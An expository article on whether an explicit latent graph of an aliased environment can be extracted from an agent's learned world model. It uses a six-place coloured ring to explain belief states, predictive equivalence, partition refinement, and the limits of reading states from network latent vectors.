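# Reading an agent's learned world model as an explicit graph

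## Aliased observations, world models and latent graphs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that repeatedly receives observations from its surroundings and chooses actions. Many agents learn from experience how their surroundings respond to those actions. This knowledge is usually stored in the weights of a neural network and in a list of numbers that the network updates at every step, neither of which contains an explicit map. Here, a map means a graph with a node for each situation the agent can be in and arrows that show where each action leads.

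When every situation looks different, drawing that graph only requires recording which observation followed which action. But if two situations look the same, these records merge them, and telling them apart requires information beyond the present observation.

### Partially observed environments

An environment is in exactly one state at any moment, and actions move it from state to state. The agent receives only observations. *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (Dzhivelikian and Panov, 2025) describes this with two functions. One takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and the other takes a state and returns an observation. In the paper's example, a floor is divided into cells, and the agent sees only the colour of the cell it stands on. If there are fewer colours than cells, some cells must share a colour, and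 the environment is partially observed. A latent state is one that the agent does not see directly and must infer from its history.

A more general version, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), replaces both functions with probabilities, so an action can fail to have its intended result and a sensor can give a wrong reading. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research to choosing the best actions in a POMDP. Reading a world model as a graph mostly requires allowing for uncertainty only in the results of actions, with a given state always producing the same observation.

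Observations that are identical in two or more different states are aliased. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to perceive and act by trial and error*, called this perceptual aliasing and showed that it destabilised the reinforcement learning algorithms of the day. An agent that picks its action from the present observation alone has to do the same thing in two look-alike corridors, even if one calls for a left turn and the other for a right. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, responded by giving the agent a predictive model to keep track of things it could not currently see. The problem persists in Aliased Maze, a test from *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026), in which corridors with repeated textures look nearly identical from the inside but require different actions.

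In *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) measure the degree of aliasing by dividing the number of distinct observations by the number of states. A value of 1 means no aliasing, and recovering the graph gets harder as the value falls.

### A ring of six places

A small example shows most of the difficulties. Six places, numbered 1 to 6 clockwise, form a circle and are coloured red, blue, red, blue, red and green in that order. The agent can move one place in either direction, and it sees only the colour of its current place. There are three colours for six places, so the measure just described is 0.5.

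A graph drawn from the colours alone has three nodes. Both actions lead from blue to red and from green to red. From red, clockwise leads to blue from places 1 and 3 and to green from place 5, so if the agent spends equal time in every place, the arrow to blue gets probability 2/3 and the arrow to green gets 1/3. Anticlockwise from red gives the same probabilities. The two actions are therefore interchangeable in this graph, even though they are opposites on the ring. An agent that steps clockwise off green and then steps back will always see green again, but the graph gives this a probability of 1/3.

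The latent graph's nodes are latent states, and its directed edges are labelled with actions and their probabilities. The ring's graph has six nodes and twelve edges. Each node has a clockwise edge to the next place and an anticlockwise edge to the previous one, both with probability 1. Each node is also labelled with its colour.

In numbers, the latent graph is a transition table, P(next state | state, action). This is the part of it for clockwise moves, with the present place on the left and the next place along the top:

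| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The anticlockwise part is the same table with rows and columns swapped. An emission table, P(observation | state), supplies the colours:

| Place | Red | Blue | Green |
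|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row of the emission table holds a single 1, because a place never changes colour. Aliasing shows up in the columns, where the red column has three 1s. A row of the transition table can spread its probability over several places. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also tested environments with slippage, where one command may carry the agent several steps. If each further step has a chance of 0.1, a clockwise move from place 1 ends at place 2 with probability 0.9 and at place 3 with probability 0.09, and the remaining 0.01 is spread over the places beyond.

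An agent that sees red has to use its history to tell whether it is at place 1 or place 3. If it has just moved clockwise and the previous colour was green, it is at place 1, since only place 6 is green. If the previous colour was blue, it is at place 3 or place 5. To be sure it is at place 3, it needs a history of at least three moves, such as seeing green, red, blue, red while moving clockwise throughout.

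Partial knowledge of this kind has a standard form, the belief state, which is a probability distribution over the latent states given all observations and actions so far. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the textbook recipe for keeping it current. It has a prediction step and an update step:

predicted(s′) = sum over all s of P(s′ | s, a) × belief(s)

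new belief(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × predicted(s′)

Here a is the action just taken, o is the observation that followed, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. An agent that wakes up on the ring and sees red gives places 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. When it moves clockwise, the prediction step shifts these probabilities to places 2, 4 and 6. Seeing blue then rules out place 6, and rescaling leaves 1/2 each for places 2 and 4. Another clockwise move shifts these probabilities to places 3 and 5, and seeing red changes nothing, since both are red. If the agent moves clockwise once more and sees green, it knows that it is at place 6.

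With six places, this calculation is easy to do by hand. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller point out that in large problems, computing or even representing a full belief state becomes intractable. The method also requires the two tables, which an agent new to the environment doesn't have.

### World models and latent vectors

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts how the environment changes when the agent acts. The literature uses the term more loosely. Zhu counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reserves the term for a pair of learned functions, one that turns observations into an internal representation and one that predicts how that representation changes when the agent acts. It excludes spatial maps as conceptually very different.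 For Dzhivelikian and Panov, a world model is a set of hidden states with a transition function, an emission function and a starting distribution.

By Dzhivelikian and Panov's definition, a world model with finitely many hidden states is already a graph, so there is nothing to extract. Most agents that people train fit the other description, because their internal representation is a latent vector, a list of real numbers that summarises the network's history up to that moment. A recurrent network, for instance, computes its new latent vector from the old one, the last action and the latest observation. This computation does not require the network to keep just one vector for each place on the ring.

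Textbooks sort learning agents by whether they build a predictor of what happens next. A model-based agent learns one and uses it to choose actions, either by planning ahead or by practising in simulation. A model-free agent learns directly from experience which actions lead to reward. In an aliased environment, both kinds need some form of memory. One simple remedy, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues list as a separate approach, is to attach the recent history to each observation. This fails on the ring if the agent passes through green, walks to place 3, and then shuttles between places 3 and 4 for a hundred steps. Its last ten colours are then the same as if it had been shuttling between places 1 and 2, so it can't work out its location from them. Instead, a model-based agent can carry forward a belief state, and a model-free agent can carry forward a latent vector in a recurrent network.

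The line between model-free and model-based agents has blurred. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues cite work in which recurrent model-free agents matched or outperformed model-based ones under partial observability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) refers to growing evidence that model-free agents learn implicit world models. So an agent with no component called a "model" may still have knowledge of its surroundings that somebody could extract.

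Accurate prediction does not by itself provide a map, though. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind language models, on random walks through a simulated room with 15 by 20 positions but only four distinct observations. It learned to predict the next observation almost perfectly. But to find the shortest path between two positions, it could only generate imagined walks, or rollouts, and the computation this requires grows exponentially with the distance. Because many positions look alike, it also could not determine whether an imagined walk had reached the target.

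### What an explicit graph is good for

Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, can plan routes on the latent graph. For the ring, it returns the route from place 1 to place 5, which is two moves anticlockwise through green. The graph of colours cannot be used to plan this route, because the start and goal are both the node "red".

If a wall goes up between places 6 and 1, somebody can delete the two edges that cross it and rerun the search without retraining, and the answer becomes four moves clockwise. The agent can also tag a node. If it has left a tool at place 3, the tag applies only to place 3, not to every red place. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues list tagging nodes and blocking edges among the uses of an explicit graph, along with reusing parts of it in a new environment and letting a person inspect it. A person can count the nodes in the ring's graph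 and see at once if one of the six is missing, which is harder to do with a few hundred real numbers.

Their paper only lists these uses, but an earlier one demonstrated several of them. In *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021) learned the latent graph of a simulated room with 48 places and four colours from a random walk of 50,000 steps. Their method reserves several latent states for each colour. The learned graph matched the room's layout, apart from a few redundant nodes. In another experiment, they learned the graph of one room and put the agent into a second room with the same layout but different observations. They kept the transition table and let the agent learn only a new emission table. After a short walk along the edge of the new room, the agent could plan a shortcut across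 places it had never visited, and the route agreed with the one from Dijkstra's algorithm. When they blocked the path, the agent found the shortest remaining route. These are toy rooms, and the reuse worked because the second room had the same shape as the first. Still, the agent had no coordinates, the method assumes nothing about geometry, and the agent receives its actions as numbers without knowing what they mean.

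*Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* studies a similar problem with a different learned graph, in layouts of 7 to 23 connected rooms. Its tests include moving the agent to a random place without warning, to see whether it can work out where it is, and putting obstacles in its way so that it has to replan.

### The claim of 2023

In these demonstrations the researchers built the agent around a graph. Most agents have no such graph, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues raised the question of whether one could be extracted from them. They observed that all the approaches to aliased environments described above contain a latent state (the latent vector), "typically in the form a vector of real numbers". None of the approaches produces a graph of the environment. They conceded that one could argue there might be a way to extract such a graph from the latent state, but "this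 is yet to be shown".

The claim concerns what anyone had demonstrated by 2023 and leaves open whether extracting such a graph is possible. It applies only under three conditions. The graph has to represent the environment, not the agent's decision rules. The environment has to be aliased, since otherwise the observations can serve as the nodes. And the graph has to be extracted from the latent vector of an agent that wasn't designed to contain one, which excludes the paper's own method, since it learns a graph directly. How far the claim still holds depends on which of these conditions later work has met, and on what the nodes of a recovered graph stand for.

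## Deciding what the nodes stand for

Before extracting a graph from an agent, somebody has to decide whether it should describe the environment, what the agent predicts, or what the agent does. These graphs can have different nodes, even for the six-place ring.

### Environment, predictions and behaviour

The graph of the environment has six nodes, one for each place. Suppose the agent patrols the ring, walking in one direction until it sees green and then turning round. A Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed output, can reproduce this behaviour with two states. One outputs "clockwise", the other outputs "anticlockwise", and seeing green switches between them. Researchers have extracted minimised machines of this kind from trained networks, but a reader could not tell from these two states how many places the ring has.

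A graph of the agent's predictions depends on what the agent has learned and how much it knows about its location. If it has learned only which colours tend to follow which, three nodes are enough. A perfect predictor needs six nodes if it always starts at the same known place, and ten if it doesn't know where it starts.

Predicting well and acting well can also require different nodes. Suppose someone repaints the ring red, blue, green, red, blue, green. Places 1 and 4 now look the same and have the same colours ahead of them in both directions, so three nodes are enough to predict every colour. But if only place 4 gives a reward, an agent that always starts at place 1 and can count its steps should treat the two places differently. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, makes the general point that two histories can give equal predictions about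 observations and still differ in which action is best. This follows from older theory. The simplest remedy is to count the reward as part of the observation, which gives places 1 and 4 separate nodes. The definition in *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) allows this.

### When two histories share a node

A history is everything the agent has seen and done so far. Two histories are predictively equivalent, and belong to the same node, if every future action sequence gives the same distribution of observations after both. In symbols, histories h and h′ share a node when

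P(o₁ … o_L | h, a₁ … a_L) = P(o₁ … o_L | h′, a₁ … a_L)

for every length L, every sequence of actions a and every sequence of observations o.

On the ring, an agent that starts at green and moves clockwise three times sees red, blue, red and ends at place 3. If it moves anticlockwise three times, it sees the same colours and also ends at place 3, so the two histories share a node. After only two moves, the histories have different nodes, because the clockwise moves lead to place 2 and the anticlockwise moves lead to place 4. If the agent then moved clockwise twice more, it would end at blue from place 2 and at green from place 4.

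Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, call these classes of histories causal states. They prove that the present causal state, the next action and the next observation together determine the next causal state. Suppose the same action and observation follow two equivalent histories. Because the histories are equivalent, the probability of that observation is the same after both, and so is the joint probability of that observation and any later ones. Dividing the joint probability by the probability of the first observation gives the probability of the later ones given the first, which must therefore also be the same. The extended histories are then equivalent too, so the classes can serve as nodes with arrows between them.

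The resulting graph is also unique. Rosas and colleagues consider world models whose state carries no information about the future beyond what the history provides. Merging all the equivalent states of any such model always produces the same graph, apart from the names of the nodes, and no smaller model of this kind makes the same predictions. Two agents with different networks would therefore share one graph if both predicted perfectly. Trained agents rarely predict perfectly, so in practice the theorem gives a target to compare them with.

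The Myhill-Nerode theorem, an older result, does the same for automata, simple machines that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem. Two sequences are equivalent if adding the same symbols to both always gives two valid sequences or two invalid ones. A finite automaton can recognise the set of valid sequences exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. For any two of its states, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. Predictive equivalence replaces acceptance or rejection with a distribution of observations.

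The continuation that separates two states can be long. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column. A column is a legal move until it fills up, so two very different boards can allow the same moves for many turns. With 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal next move in more than 99% of states. Good one-step predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model separates the right states, which motivates tests built on Myhill-Nerode.

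### From three colours to six places

If a graph is already available, a procedure called partition refinement finds out which of its nodes are equivalent. It begins by grouping the nodes by observation. It then splits any group in which the same action leads two members to different groups, and repeats this until nothing changes. On the ring, it takes two rounds:

| Round | Groups of places | Number of groups |
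|---|---|---|
| Colours only | {1, 3, 5}, {2, 4}, {6} | 3 |
| After one step | {1}, {3}, {5}, {2, 4}, {6} | 5 |
| After two steps | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} | 6 |

The first round separates the red places, because place 1 has green on its anticlockwise side, place 5 has green on its clockwise side, and place 3 has blue on both sides. Places 2 and 4 stay together because each has red on both sides. In the second round, a clockwise move takes place 2 to place 3 and place 4 to place 5. Places 3 and 5 are now in different groups, so places 2 and 4 separate, and a third round would change nothing.

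When actions have random results, two nodes stay in the same group only if they give the same observations and each action gives them the same probability of entering each group. Rosas and colleagues use a rule of this type, known as bisimulation, and show that merging nodes this way leaves the agent's possible observations and their probabilities unchanged.

The nodes have to be built from the agent's recorded histories, and a finite record gives only estimates of what follows each history. *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2022) uses an algorithm called IoAlergia, which starts with a tree of all recorded histories. It merges two nodes of the tree if they have the same observation and a statistical test finds no difference between their futures. The strictness of the test is adjustable and affects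 how many nodes remain. With too little data, the test can miss a real difference, and the algorithm then merges two different places into one node.

### Why the data do not fix the graph

Even unlimited data can't determine how many nodes the graph has. Suppose place 3 is split into two copies, 3a and 3b. Moves that used to lead to place 3 now lead to each copy with probability 1/2, and both copies are red, with a clockwise edge to place 4 and an anticlockwise edge to place 2. The new graph has seven nodes and gives exactly the same probability for every sequence of colours. So does any other split of the probability, such as 0.9 and 0.1, so infinitely many graphs fit the same data.

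Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call such graphs degenerate and say they arise from renaming nodes or from splitting or merging equivalent ones. Since the agent couldn't identify the true graph from any sequence of observations, the researchers treat all of these graphs as equally good answers. They also designed their measures of success to ignore the differences, which they expect won't affect most uses of the graph.

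Duplicate nodes do cause problems for two of the uses described earlier. If the agent leaves a tool at place 3 and tags only node 3a, it won't find the tag when it locates itself at 3b. A person who counts the nodes will find seven places, and the moves into place 3 will look random when they are not. Merging equivalent nodes fixes both problems.

Merging can also remove nodes that stand for real places. On the repainted ring it leaves three nodes for six places, and without the reward no experience would reveal the other three. Observations can determine the graph only up to renaming, splitting and merging. An environment's full graph can therefore be recovered only if each state differs from every other in some observable future.

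### The graph of a lost agent

An agent that wakes up on the ring, with all places equally likely, starts with the belief {1, 3, 5} if it sees red, {2, 4} if it sees blue and {6} if it sees green. The table shows where it can go from each uncertain belief. All places in a set are equally likely, and the outcomes depend on the colour that the agent sees next:

| Present belief | After a clockwise move | After an anticlockwise move |
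|---|---|---|
| {1, 3, 5} | {2, 4} with probability 2/3, {6} with 1/3 | {2, 4} with probability 2/3, {6} with 1/3 |
| {2, 4} | {3, 5} | {1, 3} |
| {3, 5} | {4} or {6}, each with probability 1/2 | {2, 4} |
| {1, 3} | {2, 4} | {2} or {6}, each with probability 1/2 |

From the first observation onward, the agent can be in ten belief states. It is uncertain of its location in four of these and knows it in the other six. No two give the same predictions, so predictive equivalence also yields ten nodes. Once the agent knows where it is, it never gets lost again, because its moves always work. But it can stay uncertain indefinitely by going back and forth between the belief states {2, 4} and {3, 5}.

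If an agent starts lost, a researcher who extracts ten nodes instead of the ring's six has not necessarily made a mistake, because the ten-node graph describes the agent's knowledge. Barnett and Crutchfield similarly distinguish recurrent causal states, which describe a process in the long run, from transient ones, which arise when the observer has seen only a finite stretch of the past.

The six-place graph with a random starting place gives the same probabilities for every sequence of colours as the ten-node graph, but merging can't reduce the ten nodes to six. The six-place graph needs fewer nodes because the predictions from an uncertain belief are averages of the predictions from single places. Rosas and colleagues point out that merging equivalent states misses this kind of redundancy, and they know of no general algorithm that directly builds the smallest ordinary model. If a model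 may contain negative "probabilities", an algorithm can always remove the redundancy, but nobody can then simulate the model's states or easily interpret them.

### When there are infinitely many beliefs

If an environment has finitely many states, its actions are deterministic, and each state always gives the same observation, then an agent with a fixed starting belief can reach only finitely many beliefs. Each observation rules out some of the possible starting states, and each action changes the current state that each remaining one leads to. There are only finitely many sets of starting states that could remain, and finitely many ways to match them to current states.

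This can fail when moves are random. On the ring with slippage, where each further step has a chance of 0.1, an agent might know that it is at place 2 and then repeatedly move clockwise and back, seeing red and then blue each time. It would have seen the same colours if one of those moves had carried it two places too far, so its probability of being at place 2 falls with each round trip. The probability goes from 1 to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and approaches 1/2 without reaching it. Each value gives slightly different predictions, so the six places produce infinitely many nodes.

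Randomness doesn't always have this effect. Muškardin and colleagues describe a drinks machine that beeps whenever someone inserts a coin. The first coin secretly sets the machine to coffee or tea, and each later coin may change the setting. Two versions of the machine have the same states and differ only in their probabilities. In the first, the probability of tea is 0.1 after one coin and 0.5 after any larger number, so the belief graph is finite. In the second, the first coin sets the machine to tea with probability 0.2, each later coin keeps a tea setting with probability 0.2, and a coffee setting never changes. The probability of tea is then 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and so on, so every coin leads to a new belief.

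A finite graph may still be a good approximation. Barnett and Crutchfield analyse a channel that turns an input bit into an output bit at each step and has two hidden states, A and B. In A it copies the bit, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B it either copies the bit and stays, or flips the bit and returns to A, again with equal probability. The channel is therefore always in A just after a flip. After n copied bits since the last flip, the probability that it is in B is n/(n + 1), which gives a different causal state for every n. But long runs without a flip are rare, so the channel is in one of the ten causal states from n = 0 to n = 9 over 99% of the time.

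### When a finite graph is the wrong form

A swinging pendulum's angle and speed can each take any value in a range. Two pendulums that differ slightly in either will eventually give different readings, so exact predictive equivalence assigns almost every combination of angle and speed its own node. The graph then has uncountably many nodes, too many for even an infinite list.

Dividing a pendulum's angle and speed into 100 intervals each gives 10,000 cells. But where the pendulum goes next depends on where it is within its cell, which depends on how it got there, so the cells don't summarise the history as nodes should. Smaller cells reduce the error, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of quantities. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, and 100 intervals for each would give 10²⁴ cells. Merging states with nearly equal predictions doesn't give clean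 groups, because state A can be close to B, and B close to C, while A and C are too far apart to merge. For systems like these, equations or a learned function of the continuous quantities make a better model.

A world made of many independent parts can have so many states that a person could hardly read its graph. A building with 100 places and 10 on/off switches has 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 states, and an eleventh switch would double that number. If each switch makes an observable difference, none of these states can be merged. The graph would be finite and exact, but it would repeat the floor plan 1,024 times.

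A factored model avoids the repetition by treating the state as a list of variables, each with its own transition rule. If the parts don't affect each other, the rules multiply:

P(next state | state, action) = P(next place | place, action) × P(next switch 1 | switch 1, action) × … × P(next switch 10 | switch 10, action)

This needs one graph with 100 nodes and ten graphs with two nodes each, or 120 nodes in total. If switch 1 opens a door between two places, the edges between those places depend on the switch, and the rest of the model stays the same. Kim describes learned world models that similarly use separate variables for the objects in a scene, and suggests that such a state may be easier to reason about and intervene on than a single vector.

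The saving doesn't carry over to everything the agent does with the model. To plan a route through doors that depend on several switches, it may still have to search combinations of places and switch settings. The agent's beliefs about independent parts can also depend on each other. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is on. An agent that sees the lamp lit knows that the switches are in opposite positions, but not which one is on. Giving each switch its own probability of 1/2 would lose the fact that their positions are opposite, so the agent needs a joint belief about both.

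## Why a latent vector does not show its states

A network that predicts every colour on the six-place ring correctly must have different latent vectors for places with different futures. Its predictions depend only on the current vector and the actions that follow, so two histories that end in the same vector get the same predictions. Each vector of a perfect predictor therefore belongs to exactly one node, but one node can have any number of vectors. A recording of a trained agent contains thousands of vectors, and the numbers in them don't show which vectors belong to the same node.

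### The same place gives different vectors

A recurrent network computes each new vector from the previous one, so old observations leave traces. A memory made of a single number is enough to show this. Suppose the number h starts at 0, and at every step the agent halves it and adds 0 for red, 1 for blue or 2 for green:

new h = h/2 + colour value

The agent starts at place 6, walks clockwise to place 3, and then shuttles between places 2 and 3. On its first three visits to place 3, h is 0.75, 0.6875 and about 0.672. On later visits h approaches 2/3 but never reaches it, so no value repeats. A graph with one node for each distinct value would gain another node on every visit.

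Grouping nearby values doesn't fix this. Suppose the agent instead walks clockwise from place 6 to place 2 and then steps back to place 1. On its two visits to place 1, h is 1 and then 0.75, and 0.75 is also the value from the first visit to place 3. Any group wide enough to include both values for place 1 would also include that value for place 3. This memory fails partly because it doesn't take the agent's actions as input. A network that receives the actions can keep places 1 and 3 apart, but it may still retain some information about the agent's route.

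Trained networks carry such traces. In *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids*, Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a memory task in which the reward depends only on the last ten steps. They then calculated how strongly each earlier observation affected the agent's final value estimate, its forecast of future reward. Observations more than ten steps old should have had almost no effect. In all four memory models they tested, observations from throughout the episode affected the estimate, and in one model roughly 90% of the effect came from outside the ten-step window. They did not measure distances between latent vectors, but the network computes the value estimate from the latent vector, so an old observation can affect the estimate only by changing that vector.

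### The coordinates are arbitrary

Even if each place had exactly one vector, the individual numbers would have no fixed meaning. A transformer shows this most simply. Each part of a layer reads the latent vector h through a matrix R, applies some function F, and adds the result back through a matrix W. Leaving out the rescaling that many transformers also apply, the step is

new h = h + W F(R h)

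and the network computes its output from the last vector as V h, where V is another matrix. Now take any invertible matrix A. Multiply the initial vectors by A, and replace R with RA⁻¹, W with AW and V with VA⁻¹. The step becomes

new vector = Ah + AW F(RA⁻¹Ah) = A(h + W F(R h))

The new network's vector is therefore always A times the old one, and its output is VA⁻¹Ah = Vh. The two networks give the same output for every input, though all their internal numbers may differ. The same substitution works for a recurrent network. If the network ends each step by applying a fixed nonlinear function to each number separately, most choices of A require one extra matrix multiplication, but the outputs still don't change.

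This affects any method that finds nodes by grouping nearby vectors. Suppose the vectors for places 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). Place 2 is closer to place 1 than place 3 is. If A multiplies the first coordinate by 10, place 2 moves to (10, 0), and place 3 is now closer to place 1. A clustering program could therefore find different nodes in two networks that always behave the same way.

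A linear readout avoids the problem. If a matrix P maps h to a quantity of interest, PA⁻¹ maps Ah to the same quantity. But fitting P requires examples where that quantity is already known.

### A point between two places can mean doubt

The vector may also hold a belief instead of a place. A lost agent on the ring, for example, may be in the belief state {2, 4}. If its network stores beliefs linearly, the vector for any belief is a weighted average of the vectors for single places:

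h(belief) = sum over all places s of belief(s) × h(s)

The lost agent's vector then lies halfway between the vectors for places 2 and 4. Someone who found a cluster of vectors there could easily mistake it for a seventh place.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained transformers store beliefs in this way. The data came from hidden Markov models (HMMs), which move at random between latent states and emit a symbol, or token, with each move. An HMM is in effect a latent graph without actions. The main one, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, and at each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers to predict the next token from at most ten tokens of context, without giving it the states.

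An observer who knows the HMM's probabilities can calculate the correct belief after any sequence. With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The possible beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Because every state can produce every token, none of these beliefs is at a corner, and a search for vectors that represent certainty would find none.

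Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 numbers to the three probabilities, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. The match held when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and checked it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

Beliefs in Mess3 can be worked out from the probabilities of the next token alone, so the network might represent only those probabilities. Results from a second process, RRXOR, rule this out. RRXOR emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has five states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The researchers compared distances between beliefs inside the network with distances between the correct beliefs and found an R² of 0.95,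 where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31. The full arrangement of beliefs appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers.

These systems were very small, with three to five states and two or three tokens. The experiments didn't establish whether the networks used the beliefs to make predictions.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. After the attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, the vectors form a different fractal from the one that the correct beliefs form. Attention adds a separate correction for each earlier token, whereas a correct update interprets each token in light of those before it. The rest of the layer then turns the sum into approximately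 the correct belief. The points a researcher finds therefore depend on where in the layer they read the vector.

The result holds for transformers and also for recurrent networks, which many agents use. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports essentially the same belief geometries in three types of recurrent network, and a poor fit in untrained networks.

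The most direct evidence about points between places comes from *Beliefs in feedback* by Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026). They trained a transformer on the joint output of two random automata, each of which received the other's output as input. They then replaced the part of the vector that held the belief about one automaton with a belief from a different sequence. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way from the original ones to those the new belief implied. Blending the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, as expected if a point in between means doubt. Some of the processes they tried could not be steered effectively, so this interpretation can't be assumed to hold everywhere.

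In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from small networks to six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model read sequences of 20,000 tokens from one of 40 HMMs, with no further training. Linear maps recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and inserting a different belief shifted the predictions towards that belief. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) likewise reports that a model tracks its belief about a variable hidden in more realistic text.

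The R² values need some caution because Balcells and colleagues chose HMMs that the models could predict well, and they warn that regression can appear to find structure that a network doesn't encode. In three of their four families of HMM, even sequences with little or no dependence between tokens gave surprisingly high values, though the real sequences usually gave higher ones. The effects of changing the vectors are harder to dismiss, but they could come from the part of the belief that determines the next token.

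A more basic difficulty is that these researchers fitted their maps to correct beliefs calculated from an HMM they already had. That calculation needs the transition and emission tables, and anyone who had those for a new environment wouldn't need to extract its graph. A network also doesn't have to store beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so.

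### Training decides what the vector contains

Training pushes a network to keep information that lowers its loss, and this information need not match the nodes of any particular graph. Kim arranges world models by what they compress, from models that reconstruct the observation, pixel by pixel if it is an image, to systems such as MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2, which keep only what they need to estimate future reward.

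Suppose the lights on the ring flicker at random between bright and dim. A network that reconstructs images needs a bright vector and a dim vector for each of the six places, so counting vectors gives twelve nodes. The flicker does not affect the future, so predictive equivalence would merge each pair. A network that only estimates reward could make the opposite error and use the same vector for all six places if none of them gives a reward.

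The training data matter too. Kim points out that a model trained only to predict the transitions it observes may not learn what would have happened after other actions. If an agent has only walked clockwise, it can predict every observed transition correctly without having any information about the ring's six anticlockwise edges. Its network will still predict an outcome for an anticlockwise move, but there is no reason to trust that prediction.

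Networks can also drop information that would have improved their predictions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent random processes into one of 432 tokens. Each process has a latent space of three dimensions. A joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs need only two each, or ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's vectors. The preference for separate beliefs was just as strong in a larger network whose vectors had 480 numbers, enough to hold the joint belief.

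Keeping separate beliefs about independent processes loses no information. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Since an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, the correct beliefs about the five processes now depend on each other, as they do for the lamp with two switches, and separate beliefs can't express this. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With strong noise, they later used more dimensions, but with weak noise they kept the separate form throughout. A graph extracted from such a network could therefore lack connections that would have made it more accurate.

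### The network computes edges one at a time

Knowing which place each vector stands for would still not give us the graph's edges. The world model returns the next vector (or a distribution over next vectors) for only one action at a time, so we have to run it again to find out where another action leads.

Planning with such a function means trying sequences of actions in rollouts. With two actions, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of 20 steps. Even if sequences with the same beginning share computation, trying them all takes 2,097,150 runs of the model. A search on the ring's graph needs to read at most 12 edges.

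Nearly all of that work is repetition. If the agent starts at place 1, all million sequences end at place 1, 3 or 5, because an even number of moves around the ring from there leads to an odd-numbered place. A planner that recognised a place it had already reached could stop extending that sequence, and would have only six places to explore. But the same place has different vectors after different histories, so the planner treats each arrival as a new place.

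The planner also can't detect when it has reached its goal. Suppose the goal is place 3. Places 1, 3 and 5 are all red, so all 1,048,576 imagined walks end with the right colour, including those that end at the wrong place. Dedieu and colleagues' transformer had the same problem. The planner could compare its final vector with one saved on an earlier visit to place 3, but it would then need a rule for how similar the two vectors must be to count as a match.

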